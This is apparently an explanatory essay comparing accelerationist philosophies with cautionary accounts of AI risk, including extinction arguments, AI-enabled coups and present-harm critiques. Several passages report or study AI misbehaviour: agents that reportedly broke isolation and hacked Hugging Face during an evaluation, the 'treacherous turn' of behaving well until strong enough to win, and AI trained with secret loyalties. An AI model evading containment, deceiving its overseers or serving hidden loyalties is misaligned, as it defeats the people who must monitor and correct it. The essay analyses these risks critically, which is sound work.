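*A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (Land, 2017) describes modern history as positive feedback between commerce and industry. In positive feedback, a change amplifies itself, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the sound grows to a howl. Similarly, a mill owner who buys better looms earns more, spends the profit on even better looms, and forces rivals to do the same or close. This process can continue without anyone wanting the overall result. Land concludes that it has no purpose except its own growth, and he calls mankind "its temporary host, not its master".

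He also thinks capitalism is already a kind of artificial intelligence, which for now runs on human brains. Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) explains this through his idea of "means-ends reversal", in which people first make money in order to live, and then organise their lives around making money. The essay adds that people adopted bookkeeping, bureaucracy and computers partly to avoid having to trust one another's judgement, and that automating every decision would complete this pattern.

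Land judges value by the growth of intelligence and gives human survival no special weight. Many AI researchers accept the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that a highly intelligent system could have almost any final goal. Land rejects it. As *Of Machines and Monkeys* explains, he starts from the basic drives that any intelligence would supposedly have, such as acquiring resources and improving itself, and treats them as the only ends that matter. But a drive can be useful for nearly every goal without being a goal itself. Almost everyone who wants to travel, raise children or build a church needs money, but this doesn't show that money is what they ultimately want.

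Lê traces Land's changes of position to a single motive, a wish to attack human narcissism. In the late 1980s Land hoped that an insurrection against capitalism would shake people's belief that the universe revolves around them. By 1993 he expected machines to do this better. Science and Culture quotes Lê as writing that Land finds the prospect of a future without humans joyous, and that all we can contribute is to "get out of the way".

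Land's most convincing argument is that institutions need years to consult and legislate, so a fast enough process will outrun them. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and legislators were still negotiating when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and forced them to write new rules for general-purpose models.

Land's claim that nobody can steer the process is weaker. He holds that anything able to keep feeding acceleration is capital "by essence". A state that industrialised by decree, as the Soviet Union did in the 1930s, would then count as capital too, and no example could prove him wrong. Governments have also stopped profitable technologies. In 1987 they agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and they did. Land's defenders can reply that those chemicals had affordable substitutes and gave no country much advantage over its rivals,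 while better AI might give a decisive one. This is a serious reply, but it makes the outcome depend on whether rivals can reach and enforce an agreement, a question Land treats as settled.

Even if the process were unstoppable, that wouldn't make it good, any more than spreading successfully for thousands of years made smallpox good. Palladium accuses accelerationists of a "double game", in which they call the outcome inevitable to demoralise opponents and then ask people to embrace it. If the outcome really is inevitable, they don't need anyone's support.

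### Left accelerationism: keep the machines, change the owners

Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek's *#ACCELERATE MANIFESTO for an Accelerationist Politics* (2013) accuses Land of confusing speed with acceleration. It argues that capitalism moves fast, but always within limits set by profit. As evidence, Williams and Srnicek say that people were getting slightly better gadgets each year but not the shorter working hours Keynes had predicted. Acceleration in their sense would also let people choose the direction of change. In an essay for e-flux the same year, Williams wrote that "capital alone will not deliver" a radically new society.

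Left accelerationists want to take over the existing systems of production, finance and logistics and use them for common ends. They reject a return to either local, small-scale economies or the old factory economy, which gave men security in exchange for a lifetime of boredom and relied on colonies and the subordination of women. Unlike strong techno-optimists, they say technology is necessary but "never sufficient without socio-political action".

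One of Williams and Srnicek's examples is Project Cybersyn, which the Chilean government began in 1971. Factories sent production figures by telex to a computer in Santiago so that planners could spot shortages early. When lorry owners went on strike in October 1972, officials used the telex network to direct the few lorries still running. The military coup of 1973 ended the project. Williams and Srnicek blame the failure of such experiments on political and technological constraints. Cybersyn helped during the strike, but it ran too briefly to show whether planners could manage a whole economy that way.

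Aaron Bastani, a British journalist, developed a more cheerful version in *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019). He argues that solar power, automation and biotechnology are making energy, labour and medicine much cheaper, and that firms protect their profits by keeping things artificially scarce. For example, a course of the hepatitis C drug sofosbuvir cost $84,000 in the United States when it went on sale in 2013, while researchers estimated that manufacturers could make one for $68 to $136. Defenders of patents would answer that high prices pay for research and failed drugs, so a society that abolished them would need another way to fund that work. Bastani wants more public ownership of the economy and free housing, transport, education and health care for everyone.

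AI only partly fits his argument. Copying a trained model costs almost nothing, but running it takes chips and electricity. Homes in popular places will also stay scarce, no matter who owns the robots.

Bastani, Williams and Srnicek all take human freedom as their standard of value, especially freedom from unnecessary work, and in their accounts humans stay in charge. But Williams and Srnicek's manifesto is vague about which humans. It defines democracy by its goal, "collective self-mastery", and accepts secrecy and top-down authority as part of achieving it. Citizens who couldn't vote out the planners would depend on their goodwill, like the slave with the kindly master.

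The Italian theorist Franco "Bifo" Berardi objects that acceleration only makes capital stronger. *Critique of Accelerationism* contrasts his alternative, a withdrawal into irony, art and therapy, with Williams and Srnicek's programme. His remedy would change little, but his objection is stronger for AI than for earlier machines. If automation comes before the change of ownership, workers may lose the power to strike while they still have no share of the machines. Williams and Srnicek answer that the left needs advanced technology to win such conflicts. Their strategy therefore depends on the left getting control of the technology while its supporters still have leverage.

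### Effective accelerationism and the "will of the universe"

Two pseudonymous Twitter users, Beff Jezos and bayeslord, launched *effective accelerationism*, or e/acc, in 2022. The name plays on effective altruism, a movement with many members who worry about AI. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* reports that when Jezos announced the idea in May, several users asked what it was. In December 2023, Forbes identified Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had founded a computer chip company.

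Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022), in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, gave the movement what they called a physics-first foundation. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Matter tends to arrange itself so as to capture more usable energy and turn it into *entropy*, roughly energy too spread out to do further work. The physicist Jeremy England calls a version of this *dissipative adaptation*.
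2. Life, evolution and intelligence all result from this tendency. So does capitalism, which directs resources to the organisations that use them best.
3. Planners can't control such a complex system well, because they have too little information and their models are too simple.
4. People should therefore follow the "will of the universe" and let competition develop technology freely.

The third step doesn't depend on physics. Regulators often know less than the people they regulate, and a market can try many ideas at once. Beff Jezos and bayeslord support the step with the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises faster when fitness varies more. But fitness here means success at reproducing, which can rise while individuals suffer. Variation also helps only if the population survives its failures. A town can learn from a restaurant that poisons its customers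 because most residents survive and other restaurants remain.

*What the physics supports.* *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts England's mathematics and asks how far it reaches. He builds on a result by Gavin Crooks about how likely a process is to run backwards. In simplified form:

P(backwards) / P(forwards) = e^(−S)

Here S is the entropy that the process releases into its surroundings, in natural units. A cue ball rolling at two metres a second carries about a third of a joule of energy, which friction turns into heat. At room temperature S is then about 84 billion billion, so nobody will ever see heat from the cloth push the ball back.

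England uses this to compare two states that a system might end up in. Four things affect which is more likely:

- how close each state is to thermal equilibrium, where the system would settle without outside energy
- how easily the system can move back from each state, which partly reflects how many steps the change takes
- how much energy the system turns into waste heat on the way to each state
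- how much that amount varies from one route to another

E/acc relies almost entirely on the third. The other three can outweigh it, and calculating them for a living system is practically impossible. The essay also points out that a patch of soil turns sunlight into heat whether or not a tree grows on it. A dark forest absorbs more sunlight than pale sand, but so does a lifeless car park. Mercury receives and gives off roughly as much solar energy as the Earth, and nothing lives there. England's theory also assumes an external source of energy. The Earth has the Sun, but as far as anyone knows the universe as a whole has no such source, so the theory can't show what the universe "wants".

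Even if the physics were right, it would not show that people should support the tendency it describes. The deaths of many infants were natural too, and parents were right to resist them. A tendency as strong as gravity would not need a movement to support it, and if people can resist the tendency, they need a reason not to. One commenter on the founding post illustrated the problem with a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because her body will return useful nutrients to the soil.

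A change of wording in the founding post hides the gap between physics and value. In its early points, matter converts free energy into entropy, but by the time the post recommends following the universe, civilisation converts free energy into "utility". Entropy is a physical quantity that a forest fire produces in large amounts. Utility means something worth having, and nothing in the physics shows that producing entropy also produces utility.

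Defenders have at least three replies. The first is that everyone has to base values on some fact. *The Beginning and the End* (2013), which tries to derive an ethics from thermodynamics, argues that nobody can escape the *naturalistic fallacy*, its term for deriving what ought to happen from what does happen, and that people can only commit it well or badly. Even if every ethical theory starts from something it can't prove, a theory can start from the badness of pain, which nearly everyone cares about, whereas few people care about energy flow for its own sake. People would most need guidance from a thermodynamic ethics during a crisis, but the same work admits that it is hard to tell then whether society is heading for destruction or for something better.

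The second reply is that survival requires growth. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) argues that changing environments inevitably eliminate systems that stop adapting, so halting the growth of computation would be a mistake. This argument is better because it appeals to something people already want. But a system can adapt without growing as fast as possible, and fast growth can be fatal, as when a tumour kills the patient and dies too. An appeal to survival also has to specify who survives, since a civilisation of machines that had replaced humanity would not count as humanity's survival.

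The third reply from e/acc's founders is that it doesn't matter much whether the survivors are human. They express "no particular allegiance" to biological life, and Verdon's part of the movement hopes that consciousness will move into machines and spread to the stars. *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, although critical, defends Verdon against the charge that he doesn't care about consciousness, because he thinks unconscious "zombie" intelligences would lose out to conscious ones. His hope largely depends on this claim, but the post gives almost no evidence for it. Bacteria, for example, have competed very successfully for billions of years, apparently without being conscious.

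The standard can also produce odd priorities, such as treating a profitable gambling app as a better use of money than a programme that hands out mosquito nets. Mother Jones quotes a post in which Jezos called giving to charity "a waste", because a charity doesn't sustain itself and grow as a company does.

Not everyone who uses the label "e/acc" accepts all this. Andreessen uses it but says that machines serve people. Palladium complains that many supporters use AGI as a political totem and avoid the question of extinction. Verdon does address it, and Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* quotes him as giving an existential catastrophe from AGI "zero or near zero probability". But someone who would welcome machine successors might not count the replacement of humanity as a catastrophe, so his estimate is hard to compare with other people's.

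### Buterin's d/acc: speeding up defence

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, answered Andreessen in *My techno-optimism* (November 2023). He agreed that delay usually leads to more deaths, but argued that people can choose which technologies to speed up, as well as how fast technology advances overall. He distinguished inventions that make it easier to attack from those that make it easier to defend, and proposed speeding up the defensive ones. He called this programme *d/acc*, where the "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential.

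His examples include better vaccines and indoor air filters against pandemics, software that is harder to break into, and tools that help people judge online claims. He argues that people who can protect themselves depend less on a powerful protector. Cleaner indoor air, for instance, reduces the need for lockdowns. He judges technology by whether it helps people survive and stay free without concentrating power, and in his account people remain the ones who use it.

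Sorting inventions is difficult, however. A program that finds flaws in software helps companies repair their systems, but it also helps thieves break into them. Defenders may do better in the long run, since they need to fix each flaw only once, but hospitals with old computers could suffer badly before then. Buterin's aims can also conflict. Publishing a powerful AI model spreads power, but nobody can recall the model if it turns out to help people make weapons.

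He doubts that defence alone could protect people from an AI far more capable than they are. In 2023 he suggested that humans might eventually have to merge with their machines to keep up. In January 2025 he proposed an emergency measure that few self-described accelerationists would accept: an international ability to cut the world's AI computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two.

### What a year's delay costs

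The general case for speed is that about 60 million people die each year and AI might one day prevent many of those deaths, so delay could mean more people die. This argument doesn't depend on claims about capitalism or thermodynamics.

Slowing down can also become permanent. American companies ordered very few nuclear reactors after the 1970s, partly because of safety fears and rising costs, and burned more coal than they otherwise would have. The climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution worldwide since 1971, which suggests that building more reactors would have prevented more deaths.

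But a bad enough accident with AI might kill everyone, leaving nobody to correct the mistake. A small calculation with illustrative numbers shows how the two considerations compare. Suppose that AI would eventually prevent 16 million deaths a year, that a year's delay would postpone this by a year, and that the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive.

| Effect of a year's delay on the chance of catastrophe | Expected lives saved by changing the risk | Lives lost by waiting | Balance |
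|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 0 | 16 million | 16 million worse |
| 0.1 percentage points lower | 8 million | 16 million | 8 million worse |
| 0.2 points lower | 16 million | 16 million | Even |
| 1 point lower | 80 million | 16 million | 64 million better |
| 0.5 points higher | −40 million | 16 million | 56 million worse |

On these figures, the delay is worth it if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.2 percentage points. If AI could prevent all 60 million deaths a year, the threshold would rise to 0.75 points. Someone who thinks AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone could easily believe that a year of good safety research would reduce that risk by more than either threshold. But someone who shares Verdon's estimate of nearly zero would see almost no risk to reduce. Nobody can measure such probabilities to within a fraction of a point, so the calculation is more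 useful for identifying what people disagree about than for resolving it.

It also leaves out future generations. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom calculated that a delay in settling space would prevent an enormous number of possible lives, but he concluded that reducing extinction risk matters more than speed. He argued that if those future lives count fully, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. Someone who gives no weight to people who may never exist can reject that figure, but still has to answer the calculation for people alive now.

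Supporters of speed can strengthen their case by counting other dangers that AI might reduce. Bostrom later distinguished *step risks*, which come with a transition such as building superintelligence, from *state risks*, such as nuclear war, which last as long as people stay in a dangerous situation. If nuclear war and similar dangers had a 0.1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone, and advanced AI would end them, a year's delay would add 0.1 percentage points of risk. The threshold in the first example would then rise from 0.2 to 0.3. The argument works only if AI would make the world safer from such dangers.

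The last row of the table is the argument from rivals. If a careful company stops and a careless one carries on, the delay may raise the risk. This is a reason for the careful company to stay ahead, but not for everyone to go faster. If two competitors both double their pace, a two-year lead shrinks to one year, and the leader has less time to test its systems. An agreement that slowed both would avoid the problem if each could check that the other was keeping it.

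The value of a delay also depends on how people use the time. If companies spend a year training the same models in secret, the delay leads to deaths without reducing the risk. On the same assumptions, a ten-year delay would lead to 160 million deaths and would have to lower the risk by two percentage points in total to offset them, although the later years would probably reduce it less than the first.

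### Accelerationism in American politics

Lê reports that technology figures aligned with e/acc backed Donald Trump with donations and memes in the 2024 election. In January 2025 Trump revoked President Biden's main executive order on AI safety and announced Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in AI by 2029. Several companies were to supply the money, though Lê calls Stargate a joint venture between them and the government. In July the White House published an AI plan, *Winning the Race*. The plan justified speed mainly by competition with China, and so by national advantage, which none of the accelerationist philosophies puts first.

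The right soon divided over accelerationism. In the summer of 2025, Republican leaders tried to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, campaigned against the technology executives around the president. Critics also began to cite Land as evidence of what those executives secretly believed. The Spectator, which describes Andreessen as an official adviser to the White House, quotes a guest on Tucker Carlson's show who said that Land was "really into demons". Blaze Media, a conservative outlet, observes that "accelerationist" has become a catch-all label for groups that welcome technology's destructive power.

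The label now conveys little about what a person thinks AI is for. Trump opposed Amodei's call for a voluntary slowdown, but that doesn't make him a follower of Land, who expects capital to escape everyone's control, including that of presidents. Land's politics are also far from most executives' public statements. Kritik Bakis' *Silicon Valley’s Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* describes him as abhorring democracy and imagining a rigid hierarchy under a transcendent machine intelligence.

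Some people claim that the left has largely withdrawn from this debate. Land was already saying in 2017 that left accelerationism had turned back into traditional socialism, and he was partly right. Williams and Srnicek mostly avoided the word "accelerationism" in their 2015 book *Inventing the Future*, although they still demanded full automation, a basic income and a shorter working week. Land had also claimed that no left-wing version could gain momentum, because only capital accelerates. That claim follows from his definition and explains little about why the left lost interest.

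Few left-wing politicians and scholars now want AI to arrive sooner. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes e/acc's "blind faith in markets" as more worrying than its faith in technology. In October 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a 32-hour week with no loss of pay, so that workers would share the gains from automation, a demand similar to those of Williams and Srnicek. Two months later he called for a national moratorium on new data centres.

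## Cautionary accounts: ruin, loss of control and present harm

Sanders also wants to slow AI down because it could cause human extinction. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that in November 2026 he cited Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI and puts the chance that it will wipe out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent. Reducing that risk would take different measures from sharing the gains of automation, for example through a shorter working week.

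People often call anyone who gives such warnings a "doomer", though their views differ widely. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote the bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), have put the odds of extinction at 99.5 per cent and above 95 per cent respectively. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, estimates more than 10 per cent within a decade, a figure Hinton called "not unreasonable" on British television, as Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* reports. Other critics worry about AI obeying its owners too well, or about what institutions are already doing with it.

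| Account | How the harm happens | Confidence | What is new | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-certain extinction | A superintelligence pursues aims nobody chose and uses up what people need to live | Above 95 per cent | An opponent more capable than all of humanity | A worldwide ban |
| A serious chance of extinction | The same | Often 10 to 20 per cent | The same | Safety research, regulation and a slowdown |
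| Concentration of power | AI does what it is told, but only a few people give the orders | Seldom a number | The means, though not the ambition | Checks on whoever controls the strongest systems |
| Present harm | Institutions use unfair or faulty systems on people who can't refuse | It has already happened | Very little | Rights for the people affected and liability for the institutions |

### The argument for near-certain extinction

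Yudkowsky and Soares claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods at all like today's, everyone on Earth will die. They don't predict a date. Their case rests on five premises, and critics have a serious objection to each.

*Developers can't choose what an AI will aim at.* Engineers build a modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well, not by writing its behaviour line by line, and nobody can read the result as they could an ordinary program. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which favoured ancestors who liked energy-rich food and produced people who enjoy sucralose, a sweetener with almost no energy. Training an AI to be helpful might likewise produce a system that aims at something else, which merely coincided with helpfulness during training.

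The machine-learning researcher Quintin Pope disagrees, and said in *AI Alignment Is Solved?!*, a 2023 debate published by Liron Shapira, that alignment "has been basically solved". Pope considers evolution a poor guide to AI because it could select only genes and could not correct a living person's tastes, while developers can correct the AI itself. Shapira replied that someone who studied fish and beavers a million years ago would never have predicted that one species would go to the Moon. His reply is a good reason to expect surprising abilities, but we can't infer from it what goals a system with those abilities would have.

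*A capable enough AI will behave as if it wanted things.* Training a system to finish hard tasks also trains it to get round obstacles. Yudkowsky and Soares say of the chess program Stockfish that whether it really "wants" to win is "between you and your dictionary". The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* objects that the answer affects what we should expect an AI to do. Stockfish supports the objection, because it defends its queen skilfully but never tries to stop anyone from unplugging the computer.

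However, AI agents now act outside games. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to communicate and broke into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models. *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, by the journalist Jesse Singal, recounts that OpenAI noticed only when Hugging Face told it. The agents clearly got round a barrier, whether or not they were conscious. But they were apparently working on an evaluation OpenAI had set them, so the episode is better evidence of unauthorised methods than of independent aims.

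*Almost any goal, pursued far enough, leaves no room for people.* The drives that Land treats as ends in themselves, such as acquiring resources, would be useful to an AI with nearly any goal, an idea researchers call *instrumental convergence*. The AI could kill people without hating them, as builders kill frogs when they drain a marsh.

In *Insidious Imaginaries*, a critical survey of speculation about AI, Grba (2025) sees no reason to believe that software with a fixed goal would make domination its ultimate purpose. This objection misses the argument for AI risk, which treats domination as a means to whatever goal the software has. Commenters on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* made the same complaint about Pinker, a Harvard psychologist who had mocked the idea that a tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination".

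A better objection is that even a slight concern for people might be enough to save them. The Earth receives about half a billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI could spare humanity and still take almost all of that light. Yudkowsky answered in 2024 that a man with $170 billion won't give a stranger $77, about the same fraction of his wealth. But many rich people give strangers a much larger share. The objection depends on whether training would leave an AI with any such concern, and Pope and Yudkowsky would disagree about that.

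Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity. They compare it to Stockfish, whose moves a beginner can't predict but whose victory over the beginner is a safe prediction. Critics reply that chess has fixed rules and no hidden information, while plans in the real world depend on facts that somebody has to discover by experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares also compare humanity with the Aztecs facing Spanish guns. But smallpox and tens of thousands of Indigenous allies also helped Cortés, so weapons alone didn't decide the war. An AI could also look for human allies and would probably find some, so this objection is only partly reassuring.

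Engineers usually learn from accidents, but none would survive a lost war with a superintelligence to try again. Testing weaker systems might not reveal the danger, because a system could behave well until it was strong enough to win. Bostrom calls this the "treacherous turn".

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that no observation could count against this style of argument. They run Mechanize, whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have an interest in the answer, but their objection is sound if good behaviour never counts as evidence of safety. Defenders can answer it by naming observations that would change their minds. For instance, researchers can test whether an AI behaves differently when it appears to believe that nobody is watching, and can search its internals for signs of deception. If methods that have caught planted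 examples repeatedly find no such signs, a reasonable person should lower their estimate of the risk.

In a passage reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), Pinker complained that people who fear AI build long chains of reasoning out of dubious assumptions. Arithmetic gives his complaint some support. If each of the five premises has a 90 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is 59 per cent. Being 95 per cent confident in the conclusion would require about 99 per cent confidence in each premise, and none of them is that secure.

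But someone who gives each premise only a 70 per cent chance still arrives at a 17 per cent chance of ruin, which is within Hinton's range. The calculation also covers only one route to ruin, and any other route would raise the total. The objections are therefore strong arguments against near-certainty but much weaker ones against serious concern.

### Pinker and Alexander on intelligence

On 20 September 2026, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, challenged Pinker to a public debate on AI. Pinker declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). He called such debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool" and stood by his view that most doomer scenarios are preposterous. His first example was the paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI that turns everything, including human bodies, into paperclips.

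Pinker argues that people who fear superintelligence mistakenly treat intelligence as a single quantity that increases from animals to dull humans, clever humans, AI and finally an all-knowing machine. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and its knowledge of the world is limited by what it can learn from observation and experiment.

Alexander replied on his blog. He argued that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that this is all his argument needs. He pointed to three kinds of evidence that abilities go together:

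- People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern that psychologists summarise as a general factor, *g*. Researchers have found something similar within and across animal species.
- One statistical analysis found that a single factor explains about 80 per cent of the variation in AI models' scores on a typical benchmark, whether it tests grammar, trivia or programming.
- Models that translate better also tend to write better sonnets and forecast politics better, often without specific training.

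He also cited *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines*, a joke paper from 2017 that argues no machine can be larger than a human because size has many dimensions. For example, a snake is long but thin, and a bubble has a large surface but little substance. The argument fails because a cruise ship is bigger than a person even though size has many dimensions.

Alexander clearly has the stronger argument on whether intelligence can be compared. He can also point out that in 2022 Pinker doubted larger models would overcome simple errors, such as failing to add one trophy to two, and they soon did. The evidence that abilities have risen together doesn't show how far they will rise. Alexander accepts that progress must level off eventually, but he asks why anyone should expect it to stop just below the human level.

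But the comparison with a ship doesn't answer Pinker's point about knowledge. Even a machine better than every human scientist would face the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, such as waiting for results from patients. Those delays would offer less protection against an attack on a badly secured computer, because such an attack may require only published knowledge.

Pinker and Alexander are closer on practical matters than their tone suggests. Pinker admits he underestimated language models and hadn't expected AI companies to release products so recklessly, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news report on the exchange. He takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly controlled AI agents seriously, and wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight, accountability and human control. Alexander puts the chance of extinction at 20 per cent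 and wants better safety research and an international agreement to slow AI down. Safety engineering usually improves through accidents and near misses, so Pinker's remedy is enough only if the accidents are small enough to learn from. Pinker's longer essay from November, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, separates AI safety from AI doom.

In columns for the magazine Persuasion, Fukuyama doubts that superintelligence would bring explosive growth, because a shortage of intelligence isn't the main constraint on economies. Governments often know what to do but lack the money, materials or political support to do it. He has nevertheless moved towards the cautionary side, drawing on his study of bureaucracies. He argues that a subordinate who has to ask permission for everything is of little use, so people will be tempted to delegate more and more authority to AI agents, and may find that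 they can't take it back.

Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who lectures at Stanford, has suggested that something like AGI may already exist. Yet he told Yascha Mounk, in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, that extinction by AI is a "made-up risk" from science fiction, about as likely as an alien landing. Fukuyama and Kaplan hold almost opposite views on both capability and danger, which shows that how much AI can do and how dangerous it is are separate judgements. Fukuyama's fear requires only that organisations keep handing over decisions because it is convenient, not that there be an intelligence explosion.

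### When AI obeys the wrong people

Some fears would remain even if AI did exactly what its owners wanted. People who seize power have always needed helpers, and an army of obedient machines would not refuse orders as human helpers sometimes do. In August 1991, hardliners who tried to take over the Soviet Union failed partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament building.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) set out this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups*. They describe three dangers:

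- *Open loyalty.* A head of state or of a company could replace soldiers, officials or staff with AI systems that follow his orders and nobody else's.
- *Secret loyalty.* Someone could train an AI to serve him while it appeared to serve everyone. If such a system later helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on, even into military systems.
- *Exclusive access.* A few people inside one company could use its best systems for hacking, weapons design or political strategy before anybody else had anything comparable.

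The argument that AI could help someone seize power assumes less novelty than the case for extinction. Ambitious rulers and warnings against trusting them are familiar, but a ruler who didn't need other people's cooperation would be new. Kulveit and colleagues worry about the loss of this same dependence on people. Supporters of the argument rarely quantify the risk. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei took it seriously enough to include AI companies among the groups that might seize power.

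There is some evidence for the milder claim that AI can help a government that is already in power, which is easier than overthrowing one. Martin Beraja and three other economists reported in 2023 that local governments in China bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that the purchases made later protests less likely.

Rivals would have AI too, so a president who tried to use it against the courts might face opponents with systems nearly as good. Engineers who discovered a system's secret loyalty could also expose it. These are real obstacles, but they depend on the lead being small and on enough people seeing what goes on inside the company. If AI research sped up greatly, a lead of a few months might matter much more than it does now.

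Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to build systems that refuse to help with a coup, independent auditors to search for hidden loyalties, and several institutions to share access to the strongest systems. Some of this conflicts with the treaty Yudkowsky and Soares want. It would put clusters of advanced chips under international monitoring, with a threshold as low as eight of the best chips of 2024, and governments would have to be willing to destroy a data centre that broke the rules. Someone who mainly fears dictatorship will ask who controls the inspectors. Spreading AI more widely would reduce the danger of dictatorship, but every additional developer would make a ban harder to enforce.

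### Why critics of present harm reject the talk of extinction

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 30,000 people signed it. *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes how the letter exposed a conflict, partly over identity, between people most worried about AI's existing effects and those most worried about its future power.

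Some of the sharpest criticism came from the DAIR Institute, which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded in 2021 after leaving Google. Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two colleagues replied that AI is already causing harm, and that this harm results from the decisions of people and companies. They listed the exploitation of workers, large-scale data theft, the spread of synthetic text and images, and the concentration of power among a few people. Two months earlier, Time magazine had reported that workers in Kenya earned less than $2 an hour for labelling violent and sexual text for OpenAI.

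Australia's Robodebt scheme illustrates why these critics see little that is new in kind. From 2015 the government compared the earnings that people on benefits had reported each fortnight with an average of their annual income. A woman who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then spent six months unemployed would be treated as earning A$1,000 every fortnight of the year, so she would appear to have hidden income while claiming benefits. The government wrongly demanded more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. The software did only simple arithmetic, and the damage came from officials who trusted it, made people prove their innocence and ignored warnings that the scheme was unlawful.

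Someone who starts from cases like this will dispute almost every part of the extinction frame. In that frame the harm lies in the future, but people have already lost money, jobs and liberty. The cause is often a machine that escapes control, but Robodebt did what the government designed it to do. Prospect's article likewise argues that the real answer to warnings of extinction is to challenge their framing rather than their probabilities. It quotes Bender's complaint about "how expertise is being constructed". Reporters treat people who build AI as authorities on what it will do to society, and treat scholars who study welfare systems or labour as sceptics.

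Writers also disagree about the word "humanity". Grba criticises the computer scientist Stuart Russell for writing about aligning AI with human interests as if those interests were universal and free of conflict. A landlord and a tenant want different things from software that sets rents, so a developer who wants to align it with humanity still has to decide whose interests it should serve. Avoiding extinction is an unusual interest in that nearly everyone shares it, which may be why people who fear extinction talk more readily of a single humanity.

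The two sides also describe change at different speeds. *Unknown Future, Repeated Present* (Simeone, 2022) compares Bostrom with the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who calls superintelligence a "mere logical possibility". Bostrom thinks a possible catastrophe deserves study even if it is improbable, and imagines machines replacing humanity as the leading intelligence within an hour or two. Floridi wants plausible dangers to come first. He criticizes people who rank AI as the greatest threat for writing as though war, famine and pollution were negligible nuisances.

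Simeone connects Floridi's complaint with *slow violence*, the environmental scholar Rob Nixon's term for harm that builds up gradually and out of sight, such as poisoned groundwater. She suggests that biased software is similar because each wrong decision is small and nobody counts the victims. A takeover by a superintelligence makes a far more gripping story. She also finds that Bostrom's moral priority is avoiding harm, while Floridi's is doing good. Unlike Gebru, Floridi hopes that AI will help with global warming and injustice.

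The comparison explains why one danger gets more attention, though a story isn't more likely to be true because it is dull. It also makes Bostrom seem more attached to sudden change than he is, as Simeone partly recognises. Bostrom devoted many pages to slow transitions and later stressed that he wasn't predicting an imminent intelligence explosion. Ruin can also be slow, as in the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, which resembles Nixon's slow violence more than a robot uprising.

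Critics who focus on present harm have the strongest evidence in this dispute because they can name the victims. They are also right that companies, not machines, should answer for what the systems do. But neither point shows that a more capable system would stay under control. Yudkowsky and Soares also blame companies, and a firm that deploys a faulty welfare system to save money might release an unsafe superintelligence for the same reason. Grba comes close to this view when he calls Russell's worry plausible and adds that institutions are already handing important tasks to flawed systems.

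### Does a record of failed apocalypses count against this one?

Many sceptics reply that people have heard similar warnings before. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (April 2026) says that "the demand for techno-apocalypses is much greater than the supply", and lists nuclear war, toxic pollution, overpopulation and global warming among the ways technology was supposed to destroy civilisation.

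Palladium finds no widespread fear that civilisation would end during the industrial revolution, or in the 1860s, when railways and factories were changing city life. Some intellectuals worried that Britain's coal would run out, but the public took little notice. After the First World War, the idea that new weapons would end civilisation quickly became common. A 1932 history of metals included an aside about the "steep slope of perdition", and in Olaf Stapledon's novel *Last and First Men* (1930), poison gas kills the whole population of Europe. If shock and fashion can spread such beliefs, their popularity is weak evidence that they are true. Palladium accepts that each prediction still needs its own assessment.

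The record of predicted catastrophes is less informative than it looks, partly because of survivorship bias, since nobody could look back on a correct prediction of extinction. This bias doesn't excuse the biologist Paul Ehrlich's failed 1968 prediction that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, because plenty of people would have survived to confirm it.

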